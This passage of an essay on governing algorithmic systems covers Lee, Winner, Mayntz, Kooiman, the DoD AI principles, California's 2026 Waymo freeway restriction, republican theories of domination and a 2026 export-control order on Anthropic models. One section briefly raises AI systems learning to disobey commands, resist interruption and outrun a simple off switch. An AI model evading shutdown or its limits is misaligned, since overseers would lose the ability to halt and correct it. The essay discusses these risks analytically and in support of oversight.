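Green's proposal has a gap, though. When the evidence for an algorithm is too weak, he would leave the decision to people without testing them. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that an unreliable AI does not by itself justify human oversight, because someone must also show that human involvement improves the result. Green would agree, but the same reasoning applies to his default. Four caseworkers with paper files might wrongly stop more payments than four with mediocre software, and nobody would know. Green notes that rejecting one algorithm leaves room for other reforms, but a fair test would still have to include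 the unaided caseworkers.

### Lee on technology that nobody designed

Green assumes that a government can decide whether to let a technology in. Lee, an electrical engineer, doubts that anyone steers technology to that extent. He writes that for most of his 40-year career he was under a "creationist" illusion that the things he designed resulted purely from his own decisions. He now compares this to taking personal credit for a bag of groceries, which also took centuries of progress in cars, farming and trade. He calls the mistake "digital creationism", the idea that technology results from top-down intelligent design, with a deliberate human decision behind every part.

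The philosopher Daniel Dennett used software as a standard example of intelligent design, citing a lift controller in which an engineer has planned every behaviour. Lee replied in an earlier essay for Communications of the ACM, *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, that a lift controller is unusually simple. Programmers build systems such as Facebook or banking software by combining and altering existing programs, and their languages and tools shape what they think of doing. The American defence research agency ARPA paid for some of the protocols behind the Internet, but it had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube.

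Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copied one another's boats, and a badly made boat sank before anyone could copy it, so one could say that the sea designed the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook, which is why he speaks of coevolution.

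His argument runs as follows:

1. Software develops largely through variation and survival. Programmers alter what exists, and users and circumstances determine which versions spread.
2. The technologies that spread change the people who use and develop them, and with them the conditions for whatever comes next.
3. People cannot direct a process like this and can at most nudge it. (This is the weakest premise.)
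4. Nobody, therefore, directs the development of technology.

Lee asks whether "we" are in control and answers "not really". He first questions who "we" are. He finds it absurd to think of eight billion people collectively controlling anything. If "we" are Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors, politicians or the corporations that own the computers, even a yes would not be reassuring, because they might master a technology and use it to dominate everyone else. Lee also questions what "control" means. A driver may be steering along a fixed network of roads, or along roads that change with every turn the driver takes. Lee thinks technology is more like the changing roads.

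Lee thinks laws that only restrain those who develop and sell technology are too narrow, because a technology can do harm even if every engineer behaves ethically. Believers in digital creationism write such laws because they blame bad outcomes on unethical people. Lee would also have laws address how people use technology, educate the public, and change behaviour through incentives and penalties. He expects bans on particular technologies to fail, and thinks that breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up the mutations. He also has little trust in a human in the loop, since AI is good at influencing the human.

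His main example is privacy law. He thinks it has produced small print and annoying popups but little privacy, because people give up their data even when told how companies will use it. This is good evidence against rules that leave the decision to each user, but much weaker evidence against rules that forbid a practice outright, since those do not depend on what users click.

A more general problem with the premise that people can only nudge an evolving process is that selection can be deliberate. Cattle breeders do not design cows, but they increase milk yields over generations. Lee describes programming as partly "husbandry". An aviation regulator that refuses to certify an unsafe aircraft is selecting among designs, as the sea does in Alain's story, but it does so deliberately and before anyone dies. Lee also concedes in Communications of the ACM that some safety-critical software, including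 that of lifts and aircraft, comes from top-down design, although the methods for developing it have evolved. Payment and benefits systems could be developed more like aircraft software than like Facebook if governments are willing to pay for the same care.

Partial control is also a form of control. Lee ends with the hope that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker, and a captain whose nudges reliably bring the ship to port controls it in any ordinary sense. The builder of Wiener's chess machine had the same kind of partial control. So the disagreement is largely about how reliably the nudges work, and that will differ between a social network with billions of users and a benefits office with one software supplier.

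Lee is less pessimistic than the word "illusion" suggests. In an interview with Rorotoko, he says that people who fear losing control of AI will not be reassured that they "never really had control". But in *Homo ex machina*, a German-language review of Lee's work, Kubes (2024) interprets him as cautiously optimistic because he sees digital technology more as an extension of the human mind than as a threat to it.

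### Winner on mastery and changing ends

Lee's argument is about how technologies come into being, while Winner is more interested in what happens to people's purposes once a large system is running. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every version of the idea that technology has escaped human control. He writes that the idea is on its face "patently bizarre", so he wants to know why so many sensible people have held it.

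Winner's explanation starts with the ideal of mastery. Western thinkers have usually described people as masters and their tools as slaves. Aristotle thought that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself. Francis Bacon considered power over nature a nobler ambition than power over other people. According to Winner, the ideal depends on the beliefs that people understand what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is a neutral tool. All three beliefs have become doubtful, and Winner describes technologies as "tools without handles". Specialists understand little beyond their own part of a system, some systems seem to grow by their own momentum, and technologies favour some ends over others.

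The book's central idea is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In one of Winner's examples, schools adopted standardised, computer-scored multiple-choice tests to measure education. The tests then changed what schools taught, because they could not measure writing and so gave teachers less reason to teach it. Some people in education worried that pupils' writing was getting worse.

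On a larger scale, organisations that depend on expensive, interconnected technology need stable conditions, and Winner describes several ways in which they get them:

- They avoid the uncertainty of markets by buying their suppliers, using their size to set prices, or signing long contracts, as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had described.
- They influence the political bodies that regulate them, as railways, oil companies and utilities have done.
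- They look for new missions when the old ones run out. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and space colonies. In Winner's view the underlying reason was always to keep the organisation together.
- They promote the needs that their own products serve.

The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose the software produces a monthly figure for money saved, and the minister starts setting targets for it. Caseworkers learn that the quickest way to meet a target is to confirm more stops. When savings fall because the software has already found the obvious cases, the director proposes using it on student grants. The office has then moved away from its original aim of paying the right people without anyone deciding to abandon it.

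Winner's case, set out as an argument, needs four premises:

1. People master a technology only if they choose its ends independently and it then serves those ends.
2. Organisations that run large, interconnected systems try to control the markets, political decisions and needs on which those systems depend.
3. In doing so, they reshape the ends that the systems serve.
4. The requirements of the systems explain this better than the interests of the people in charge. (This is the weakest premise.)
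5. Mastery is therefore a misleading ideal, and putting better people in charge would not achieve it.

Winner argues that one should ask what governs as well as who governs. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending whom Winner quotes, thought this was a mistake. "Men may be captives," he wrote, "but only of other men." An aircraft company that lobbies for an unnecessary bomber has owners who profit from it, so greed would explain its conduct without any theory of technology. Winner can partly answer this objection, because his best examples of organisations that write their own rules are public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which have no shareholders. But public officials have budgets and careers to protect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar systems under different owners or leaders to see whether their ends change in the same way.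 Winner claims only that economic forces may not be decisive.

Melman also feared that such theories make people feel powerless. The theories can also give people who have power an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed the regime's crimes on modern technology. Winner rejects the excuse, but he is struck by how willingly audiences in Europe and America accepted it. A benefits director could likewise blame an algorithm for cutting off a family's payments. If the public does not believe her, the kind of oversight Green criticises lets her blame the caseworker who approved the decision. Either way, she avoids mentioning her own decision to buy the software and keep using it.

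This is a serious objection to careless talk of runaway technology, but it does not refute Winner, since people can misuse a true claim. He also insists that human beings think, decide and act at every stage, and he denies that "the car literally drives itself". He argues that drivers misunderstand their relation to the car. He accepts that his approach is one-sided and that similar ideas have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies.

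### What each claim would and would not imply

| If this is true | It would imply | It would not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Green: people do not do the overseeing that laws assign to them | Legislators should stop treating a human reviewer as sufficient protection, and agencies should test reviewers before relying on them | That every form of review must fail, or that nobody can refuse, limit or withdraw a system |
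| Lee: technology coevolves with its users | Rules for developers and ethics courses for engineers are not enough, and regulators must keep revising rules as people's habits change | That bans never work, or that engineers cannot control a particular aircraft or payment system |
| Winner: large systems reshape the ends they serve | Someone who does not depend on a system should regularly check whether it still serves its original purpose | That it makes no difference who is in charge, or that those people are blameless |

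The claims also create problems for one another. Green relies on a public body that can reject software. If Lee is right, a single vote before adoption settles less than Green hopes, because staff and claimants will change how they use the software afterwards. If Winner is right, the agency that writes the justification may already have adapted its goals to the software it wants to buy, and the councillors who review the justification may depend on the same supplier. The council could vote again after the office has used the software for a few years, but by then the entrenchment Collingridge described may make the software hard to reject.

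## The view that systems should be governable, not mastered

Supporters of governability start from the problem that a council can vote against a piece of software but be unable to act on the vote because it can no longer do without the software. They accept that nobody will foresee or direct most of what a large system does, and they ask what would make the council's vote effective. Political scientists asked much the same question about whole societies decades ago.

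### How governments learned the limits of steering

Renate Mayntz, a sociologist who took part in German research on government for more than twenty years, writes in *Steering* that West Germany went through a "planning euphoria" in the late 1960s. Her colleagues described the government's task as *Steuerung*, or steering, a word they used to translate "control" from cybernetics. Many reforms then missed their goals, and researchers tried to find out why. At first they suspected poor planning, such as too little data or money, or a wrong theory of causes. Later they found that well-designed policies also failed, because the officials who carried them out had other interests or the people they targeted resisted.

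Mayntz (2009), in *Über Governance*, describes how researchers moved from studying *Steuerungsfähigkeit*, a government's ability to steer, to studying *Steuerbarkeit*, or governability, which depends on the structure and behaviour of whatever the government is trying to steer. Governability differs from one field to another. A government can negotiate with the few large organisations that dominate an industry, but not with every single-parent household. A benefits office faces both situations, because it deals with one software supplier and thousands of claimants who have never met.

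The research also undermined the idea that the state is society's control centre. In Germany's public health system, organisations of doctors and hospitals bargain with the health insurance funds over fees. The state takes no direct part, but it can step in by law if the results are poor. Mayntz calls this self-regulation "in the shadow of hierarchy" and thinks it can work better than either state control or self-regulation alone. In her view, the state has changed how it exercises control rather than simply losing it.

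Mayntz therefore agrees with those who doubt that systems can be mastered. She writes in *Steering* that forcefully guiding a process to a defined end "becomes an illusion" in a world with so many interdependencies. But she does not conclude that nobody can set limits. She also criticises her own field for assuming that governments act to solve public problems, when they often act to gain or keep power. Even if a benefits office were easy to govern, its governors could use it for their own ends.

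### Three places to look for governability

The Dutch governance scholar Jan Kooiman developed the concept further with colleagues who studied fisheries. *Interactive Governance and Governability* (Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues, 2008) defines governability as "the overall capacity for governance of any societal entity or system". This definition is nearly circular. Their more useful idea is that the capacity lies in the system to be governed, the governing system, and the interactions between the two.

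In a fishery, the system to govern includes the fish and their habitat as well as the boats, processors and markets. The nature of this system affects how well it can be governed. Tropical coastal waters are generally much more diverse and complex than temperate ones, a difference that most fisheries management models leave out. Many developing countries have nevertheless copied their fisheries organisations from developed countries. The governing system also has weaknesses, since many fisheries problems are too large for one state and international bodies are often too weak to take over.

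The benefits office could fail in any of the three places:

- The software may be a statistical model whose errors follow no pattern that anyone can describe, so nobody can write a rule to exclude them.
- The director may understand the errors perfectly but have no authority to change the supplier's contract.
- The software may be simple and the director powerful, but appeals may go to a separate tribunal that never tells her which kinds of cases she is losing.

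Better software would help only with the first problem. Separating the problems is more useful than asking whether the software is "under control", because it shows which part needs repair.

Kooiman and colleagues also distinguish three orders of governance. The first deals with everyday problems, the second with the institutions and rules for handling them, and the third with the values behind the rules. In the office, a caseworker who restores a payment is doing first-order work. A council that lowers the cap on daily stops is doing second-order work, and one that debates how many wrongful stops are acceptable to prevent one fraud is doing third-order work. Caseworkers can spend years correcting the same errors because nobody is doing the second-order work.

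Kooiman and colleagues compare governance to many hands moulding clay on a potter's wheel. Some hands have an advantage, but none completely determines the shape, and the clay itself responds to them. Claimants also respond to the system that governs them. If they learn that reporting a new address often leads to a stopped payment, some will delay reporting it, and the software's records will be less accurate.

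The theory had no measure of governability in 2008, and Kooiman and colleagues listed developing and testing one as the next step. An official could therefore use the concept to decide what to examine, but not to determine whether one office was more governable than another.

### The Pentagon's narrower meaning

The US military uses "governable" in a sense closer to engineering. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists it as the fifth principle. The Department of Defense promises to design AI that fulfils its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

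The reasoning comes from the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a white paper by a panel that advises the department. The board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and thought people could not be in the loop all the time because of the scale, speed and cost of the work. Its wording allowed for "human or automated" disengagement, but the department left that phrase out.

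The board also considered requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against this because the military already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI might constrain the department. A missile in flight may therefore not fit the most familiar idea of a governable machine, which is one that someone can always switch off.

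In Kooiman's terms, the principle mainly covers the system to be governed. It does not specify who decides what counts as "unintended", and in practice the department would decide. The principle does not protect people whom a system harms as intended, although the laws of war may.

The principle also depends on the people in charge wanting to keep it. In January 2026 the department published a new AI strategy that left out its AI ethics principles, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" but does not explicitly withdraw the department's older preference for meaningful human control. Defense One expects commanders to interpret that preference differently or perhaps ignore it. The off switches on existing systems would still work, but there could be less pressure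 to use them or to build them into new systems.

### Five properties of a governable system

The engineers explain what a machine must allow, and the political scientists complement this by explaining what people must be able to do with it. Together with Collingridge's work, the two traditions support five properties.

Failures must be observable. The Defense Innovation Board wants designers and users to map the ways a system might fail, including attacks, influences that the model leaves out, changes the system makes to itself, and breakdowns between people and machines. It also wants systems to detect when they have moved outside the conditions they were designed for. The benefits software could flag a claimant with three part-time jobs as unlike anyone in its training data. The office also needs evidence that does not come from the software. A rise in rent arrears among people whose payments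 it stopped would reveal errors even if none of them appealed.

People outside the system must be able to change its limits. This is second-order governance in Kooiman's sense. Mayntz's health example shows why those who run the system should not be the only ones with this power. If the council can lower the cap on stops only by paying the supplier and waiting six months, it has very little power to set limits.

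A system that people can interrupt needs a fallback. According to the Defense Innovation Board, a system that can't handle a situation can ask a human operator for guidance or halt. Where halting everything at once would be dangerous, the board recommends "graceful failure". For the office, the safest default is probably to keep paying each claimant the last confirmed amount.

Changes must be reversible. Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can easily undo supports this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also supports it, arguing that people who delegate work to AI do not lose meaningful influence by doing so if they keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The office must therefore be able to reverse both a decision and the adoption of the software, which means keeping some staff who can still check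 claims by hand.

A system's parts must be able to fail or be replaced separately. The Defense Innovation Board recommends isolation for complex systems, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* recommends modular design for public governance. The office could disconnect the housing data while still using the tax data, or suspend the software in one district. The board warns, however, that developers may find it impossible to test every interaction between layered systems. Parts designed to be separate may still affect one another in use.

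A simple calculation shows how the properties work together:

wrongful stops before correction = wrongful stops per day × (days to notice + days to act).

Suppose the office makes 100 wrongful stops a day, takes 30 days to notice a fault and needs another six to act. It will wrongly stop 3,600 payments. If the office caps stops at 200 a day and the share of errors stays the same, wrongful stops fall to 20 a day and the total to 720. If an alarm also shortens the time to notice the fault from 30 days to four, the total falls to 200. Both measures reduce the harm without anyone making the software more accurate or learning to predict it. But 200 households would still be without money, so how quickly the office can repay them matters too.

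### California's restriction on driverless cars

A recent case shows several of these properties. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Other incidents included a car that tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. A video of the attempt spread widely.

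Six days after the closure incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department had found that driverless operation on freeways posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", a phrase Potter quotes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

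The regulator narrowed the range of roads on which Waymo could use its cars without a driver. It did not need to know why the cars had misread the closure or how to correct their software. Cars could still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo said that testing with trained specialists would continue, so the company could keep working on the problem, as reported in EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the issues, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

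Waymo was easier to govern than a benefits office for several reasons. Its failures happened on public roads, where police, construction workers and other drivers could see them. It needed a permit, so the state could already enforce limits. Freeways are also easy to distinguish from other streets. Passengers who could no longer ride on a freeway could take a slower route or another taxi, whereas a family whose benefits stop has no other benefits office to try.

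The regulator also acted only after repeated incidents, and its order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that Waymo had also been driving on freeways around Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company chose to stop there too, but California could not have made it do so. Potter adds that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026 after safety problems, so the first had not prevented further problems.

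By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A limit on where cars may drive is especially useful in such cases, because it can take effect before engineers know how to repair the fault. The fault still needs to be repaired, however, and the regulator will eventually have to judge whether the repair works, probably relying on Waymo for much of the evidence.

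Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company also says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If its cars are similarly safe on freeways, the restriction put some passengers in more danger by leading them to switch to human drivers. Still, an average can hide a serious weakness, and a car among road workers is a good reason to act before anyone is hurt. The case shows that a regulator can enforce a limit on a fleet it cannot direct, but not that this limit made the roads safer overall.

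### Governable stacks

In California, a state agency did the governing. In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider asks whether the people who use a technology could govern it themselves. A "stack" is a set of hardware and software that works together, and Schneider also counts the companies that own the servers, their investors and users' habits as layers of it. A stack becomes governable when the people who depend on it can make decisions about it together.

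Schneider's main example is May First Movement Technology, a web hosting and cloud services cooperative with about 850 members, most of them activist organisations in the United States and Mexico. Members own the servers jointly and take part in decisions through online ballots and bilingual conference calls, without having to learn to code. He contrasts this with large platforms, where users can often delete their own data but have no say over what the company does with everyone's combined data.

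Schneider proposes three strategies. Sovereignty means that the people who depend on a technology look after it and can keep outsiders from controlling it. Democracy makes those in charge accountable to the other members. Insurgency means using the technology to challenge powerful companies and governments. He compares a governable stack to the spinning wheel with which Gandhi resisted the British textile monopoly, because a small tool that people manage themselves can become part of a larger struggle.

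Schneider acknowledges difficulties at his own university laboratory. It runs its own software for chat, file-sharing and polls, but most students have had little part in decisions about it, and a distant hosting company owns the servers. When the system has problems, students are often reminded why they prefer commercial services. He fears that the laboratory has taken at least as many steps back as forward. This evidence comes from one small group, but it points to an easily overlooked drawback, which is that governing takes time that many people would rather not spend.

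The benefits office could adopt part of the idea. For example, claimants might elect members of the board that sets the cap on stops, and the board could hold a vote before the office changes supplier. Claimants could not take over the whole system as the members of a cooperative can. Taxpayers also have a stake in it, and someone who has just lost a month's income may have no time for meetings.

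Schneider's work also raises the question of who should be able to govern whom. He wants communities to become "ungovernable" to the companies and states that would dominate them, and he praises May First for challenging government demands for members' data. But he notes that racist and authoritarian groups are building dedicated networks too. A network that its members govern well may be very hard for a court or regulator to govern, so describing a system as "governable" is incomplete without specifying who can govern it.

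### Is governability just weaker control?

Critics can object that governability is just control with a more modest name and lower standards, because a stop order still has to work. California's restriction would have been useless if the cars had kept driving on freeways, and a cap on stopped payments works only if the software stays within it. On this view, people who cannot control a system should admit it.

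Much of this is correct, since every effective limit is a form of control. Supporters of governability reject only the demand for mastery. They demand less control in one respect, as when California had no influence over how a Waymo car changes lanes.

The two ideas still differ, and a test can separate them. Suppose that the benefits software develops a fault that nobody planned for, such as stopping payments to people who change their surname when they marry. Suppose also that the director sees nothing wrong. Four questions then matter:

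1. How would anyone outside the office find out?
2. Who could limit or halt the software without the director's consent, and how soon?
3. What would claimants live on in the meantime?
4. Who could make the office repay them and change the rule?

The director has control to the extent that she can make the software do what she wants, which can differ from how governable the arrangement is. If she understands every line of the software but nobody can overrule her, she has excellent control and the arrangement is barely governable. If nobody can predict the software, but an outside body can halt it within a day while payments continue, her control is poor but the arrangement is fairly governable. The critics would be right that one word is enough if control and governability always rose and fell together, but these cases show that they don't.

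California does reasonably well on the test. People on the road could see the failures, the state could act without Waymo's consent, and passengers had other ways to travel. It does less well on the last question, because stopping the rides is easier than making sure the fault is gone.

A system can pass the test even if its governors are untrustworthy. An outside body that can halt the software within a day might do so to punish a district for how it voted, and claimants would then also need some power to contest that body's decisions.

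### The control that governability still needs

Governability requires people to control a few things very reliably, rather than everything. The system has to stay within its limits, a stop command has to reach every copy of it, the fallback has to start, and the operator must not be able to alter the records that reveal failures. These are narrower tasks than predicting every decision, so engineers can test them more thoroughly.

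Even this much control can be hard to achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detecting a problem among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. For example, if a dozen agencies have copied the benefits software, switching it off at one leaves it running at the other eleven.

Systems that learn are also harder to govern because interrupting them can affect what they learn. The Defense Innovation Board cites research in which systems trained by reward learned to behave optimally despite interruptions, but it calls this "no easy task". The Board also thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI might learn to disobey commands. If a system can evade its limits, even good institutions cannot make it governable.

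Some harms, such as an eviction, may also be impossible to correct, so someone has to prevent them. Governability then requires the kind of advance control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The council could correct the software's errors afterwards when it withholds small supplementary payments, but require someone to speak to the tenant before it withholds money for rent.

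## When the power to govern a system becomes power over people

An outside body that can halt the benefits software within a day has power over the office, and through it over everyone who lives on the payments. In republican political theory, which is named after the Roman republic, that power would be domination if nobody can check it, even if the body only ever uses it to correct faults.

### The kindly master

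Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the idea with a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master is willing to let him. The master could still block any of the slave's choices whenever he wanted, which Pettit calls standby control.

Two older theories of freedom miss this. Thomas Hobbes thought people were unfree only when something prevented them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that an open door is not enough if a doorkeeper can shut it at will.

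Suppose the director of the benefits office can stop any payment without giving a reason, but has never done so. A claimant who gets her money every Friday is thinking of criticising the office in the local paper.

| Theory | What makes a choice unfree | Is she free to criticise the office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something prevents the option the person prefers | Yes, because nothing prevents her |
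| Berlin | Other people interfere with any of the options | Yes, because nobody has interfered |
| Pettit | Someone else has control over any of the options | No, because the director could stop her payments for it |

The claimant may well keep quiet. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, points out that a slave will probably do what he expects his master to want, so the master controls him without intervening. Even if the claimant is brave enough to write to a newspaper, Pettit would still call her unfree, because domination depends on the director's power, not on how she reacts to it.

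Pettit also finds domination in marriages where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in jobs where the employer can fire people at will. Domination comes in degrees. A director who would lose her post for stopping a payment out of spite has less power over claimants than one who would get away with it.

Some interference does not dominate the person it restricts. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. The friend promises to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key without notice and the friend refuses, the friend restricts his choice, but on the man's own terms. If the friend kept the key for his own reasons, even kind ones, he would dominate the man. A speed limit or a cap on stopped payments can likewise restrict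 people without dominating them, provided they control whoever sets it.

### Shared control, public reasons and contestability

Nobody can control a government as personally as the man controls his friend. A state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit proposes that citizens share equally in controlling the state. They elect those with general powers, such as legislators. The law limits what officials may do by dividing power between them and entrenching basic rights. Citizens can also challenge official decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

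Officials must justify what they do by common reasons, which are considerations that all sides accept as relevant. For example, they can stop a payment because the claimant's income is above the limit, even if she disputes the figure, but not because her district voted for the other party. When common reasons support more than one policy, officials need a way of choosing between them that people also accept for common reasons. A rule justified this way can go against a claimant without putting her at anyone's mercy.

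The ability to contest decisions matters especially to claimants because they are usually a minority and can lose every vote. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain in *Rule by Automation* that, in Pettit's view, individuals and groups need equal votes and the ability to contest public decisions, because a majority can dominate people too. Contesting a decision requires access to a lawyer and reliable information about what the government is doing, for instance from an independent statistics office.

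People who can complain about a decision cannot necessarily contest it. Mueller describes CyberFolk, a companion to Stafford Beer's Cybersyn project in Chile. It would have put a dial in every home so that people could show how happy they were with a policy or a televised speech. Mueller asks how turning the dial would have changed any law, and the designers had no answer. An online complaints form has the same problem if nobody has to act on it. In the benefits office, claimants can contest a decision if someone other than the director must hear the case, can overrule her, and rules before the rent is due. They can contest a rule if a series of successful appeals forces the office to change it.

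This does not require a vote on everything. Pettit would rather have governments appoint judges and statisticians, under strict conditions of openness and accountability, than have voters elect them. An elected tribunal might rule against unpopular claimants to please its supporters.

Pettit has two tests for whether people have enough protection. Citizens pass the eyeball test if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A state passes the tough-luck test if those who lose out can attribute a decision to bad luck rather than to officials' hostility or indifference to their interests. Neither test produces a score. A survey of claimants' feelings would not show whether the office passes either, because how afraid people feel depends on their temperament as well as on whether they have good reason to be afraid. Reasonable observers could disagree about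 the result, but they would at least be examining the claimants' position rather than the director's intentions.

### Developers with unchecked power

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, applies republican theory to AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. The argument has four steps:

1. People depend on these sectors for their basic liberties. Someone who does not get medical care, for example, may be unable to find a job.
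2. AI systems increasingly shape how these sectors make decisions.
3. The power to decide how the systems work lies mainly with those who develop and deploy them, and the people affected have no means of controlling it.
4. Those who develop and deploy the systems therefore have arbitrary power over people's basic liberties.

A common proposal is to require systems that people can understand. Maas agrees that accountability probably needs this, but does not think it is enough. A dictator could explain exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, and they would still be at his mercy. Consultation has a similar weakness, because developers can invite people to comment on a design and then ignore them. Maas wants the law to give citizens "participation teeth", meaning formal powers to force developers and deployers to include their input. For instance, claimants' representatives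 might have the right to block a new version of the benefits software until the supplier has tested it on people who share a tenancy.

A developer's arbitrary power varies between systems. It has a great deal if it can change the software overnight without telling anyone, but little if its contract lets the office inspect and reject every update and a regulator can ban the product. Maas gives good reasons to expect weak control, including opaque models and gaps in the law, but does not measure control for any particular system.

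Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, traces developers' domination of users to three sources: how decision-making power is distributed, the technical limitations of AI, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken users. Better explanations of AI systems mainly address the technical limitations, so a company could explain its systems very well and still keep most of its power over users.

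### When nobody in particular dominates

Suppose the benefits office shares its fraud flags with the housing agency, which passes them on to landlords and banks. The software wrongly flags a woman, who then cannot rent a flat or open a bank account. Nobody meant her any harm, and each organisation follows its own rules, but none of them can correct the error everywhere.

For Pettit, domination in the full sense begins when someone gains control over another person. If only one landlord will accept a tenant, he can raise the rent or walk into her room, and she can't risk objecting. Pettit says that arrangements like this exercise "a sort of structural domination" because they more or less ensure that someone will be able to dominate the people they disadvantage.

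Other republicans think that structures can dominate people even without such a landlord. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of an armed mugger waiting in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman. But the authorities would punish him for attacking a man, so his power over men does not reflect any difference in standing. Gädeke thinks women are dominated because of their lower standing in law and society, which exists whether or not a mugger ever enters the park. On this view, the flagged woman is dominated as soon as the shared records give her a lower standing than other tenants.

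Pettit rejects extending this idea so that any impersonal constraint counts as domination until people take charge of it. Languages change without anyone choosing the changes, and he finds it implausible that people ought to regulate every language as the Académie française tries to regulate French. This objection doesn't apply to Gädeke's view, because her view concerns unequal standing, not constraints in general.

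The structural view has a practical advantage for shared infrastructure, because an official who follows it can limit the sharing of flags at once, without waiting for an exploitative landlord to appear. But it does not identify who must make the change. In practice, both views call for giving some body the power and the duty to correct a false flag everywhere it has been shared.

### Governors who control people through systems

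A body that could correct records held by every landlord and bank would itself have considerable power. Mueller thinks people who want to govern digital systems tend to overlook this. He argues that physics lets engineers control rockets, and that a comparable technology for steering society would necessarily control people, as components of the system.

The Technocracy movement, which had hundreds of thousands of members in the United States and Canada in the 1930s and 1940s, believed that engineers should be the ruling class. In the 1950s its members became excited by cybernetics and the prospect of an automatic mechanism that would make all political and economic decisions. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that the principles for automatically regulating machines also applied to economies. Mueller's point that a society has no single goal is an objection to all of these views,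 because anyone who steers a society towards one goal overrides the people who have other goals.

This argument is strong against replacing politics with engineering but weaker against limits on particular systems. A council that lowers the cap on stopped payments does control the director and her supplier. But by Pettit's standard, it does not dominate them if they share in controlling the council and can contest what it does.

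Mueller (2024) also argues, in *Rethinking AI Governance*, that "AI" is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate thing that governments could govern. According to a version of the abstract in The Living Library, he compared five proposals for governing AI with this model and found that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all four elements. "Governing AI" would then mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller expects many such proposals to be unworkable, or to centralise so much power that they backfire on the people who made them. He would instead regulate particular applications, which he thinks would be freer and more effective.

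Whether he is right depends on what a government is trying to do. To stop everyone in the world from running a certain kind of model, it would indeed need power over data centres, networks and private computers, but it needs power only over a benefits office to stop that office from using an untested model. Mueller's alternative is harder to apply to general capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, which help both the people who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. A rule for one application will not cover such capabilities.

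### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government soon tried to restrict two general-purpose models directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then needed a licence to make them available to any foreign person anywhere. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

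Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 30 June the department told the company that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

The order supports Mueller's claim that controlling digital systems means controlling people. It sorted people by nationality, so an engineer could lose access to a model she had helped to build. Americans, whom the order did not cover, also lost access because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality, so a restriction on two models could lead to identity checks on millions of people.

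The order counts against Mueller's claim that governing AI requires control of all distributed computing. The department wrote to one company, Anthropic, and the models were unavailable within hours. This was possible because Anthropic provided them as an online service that it could switch off. If people had already downloaded copies, Anthropic could not have recalled them, and enforcement might have required something closer to the control Mueller fears.

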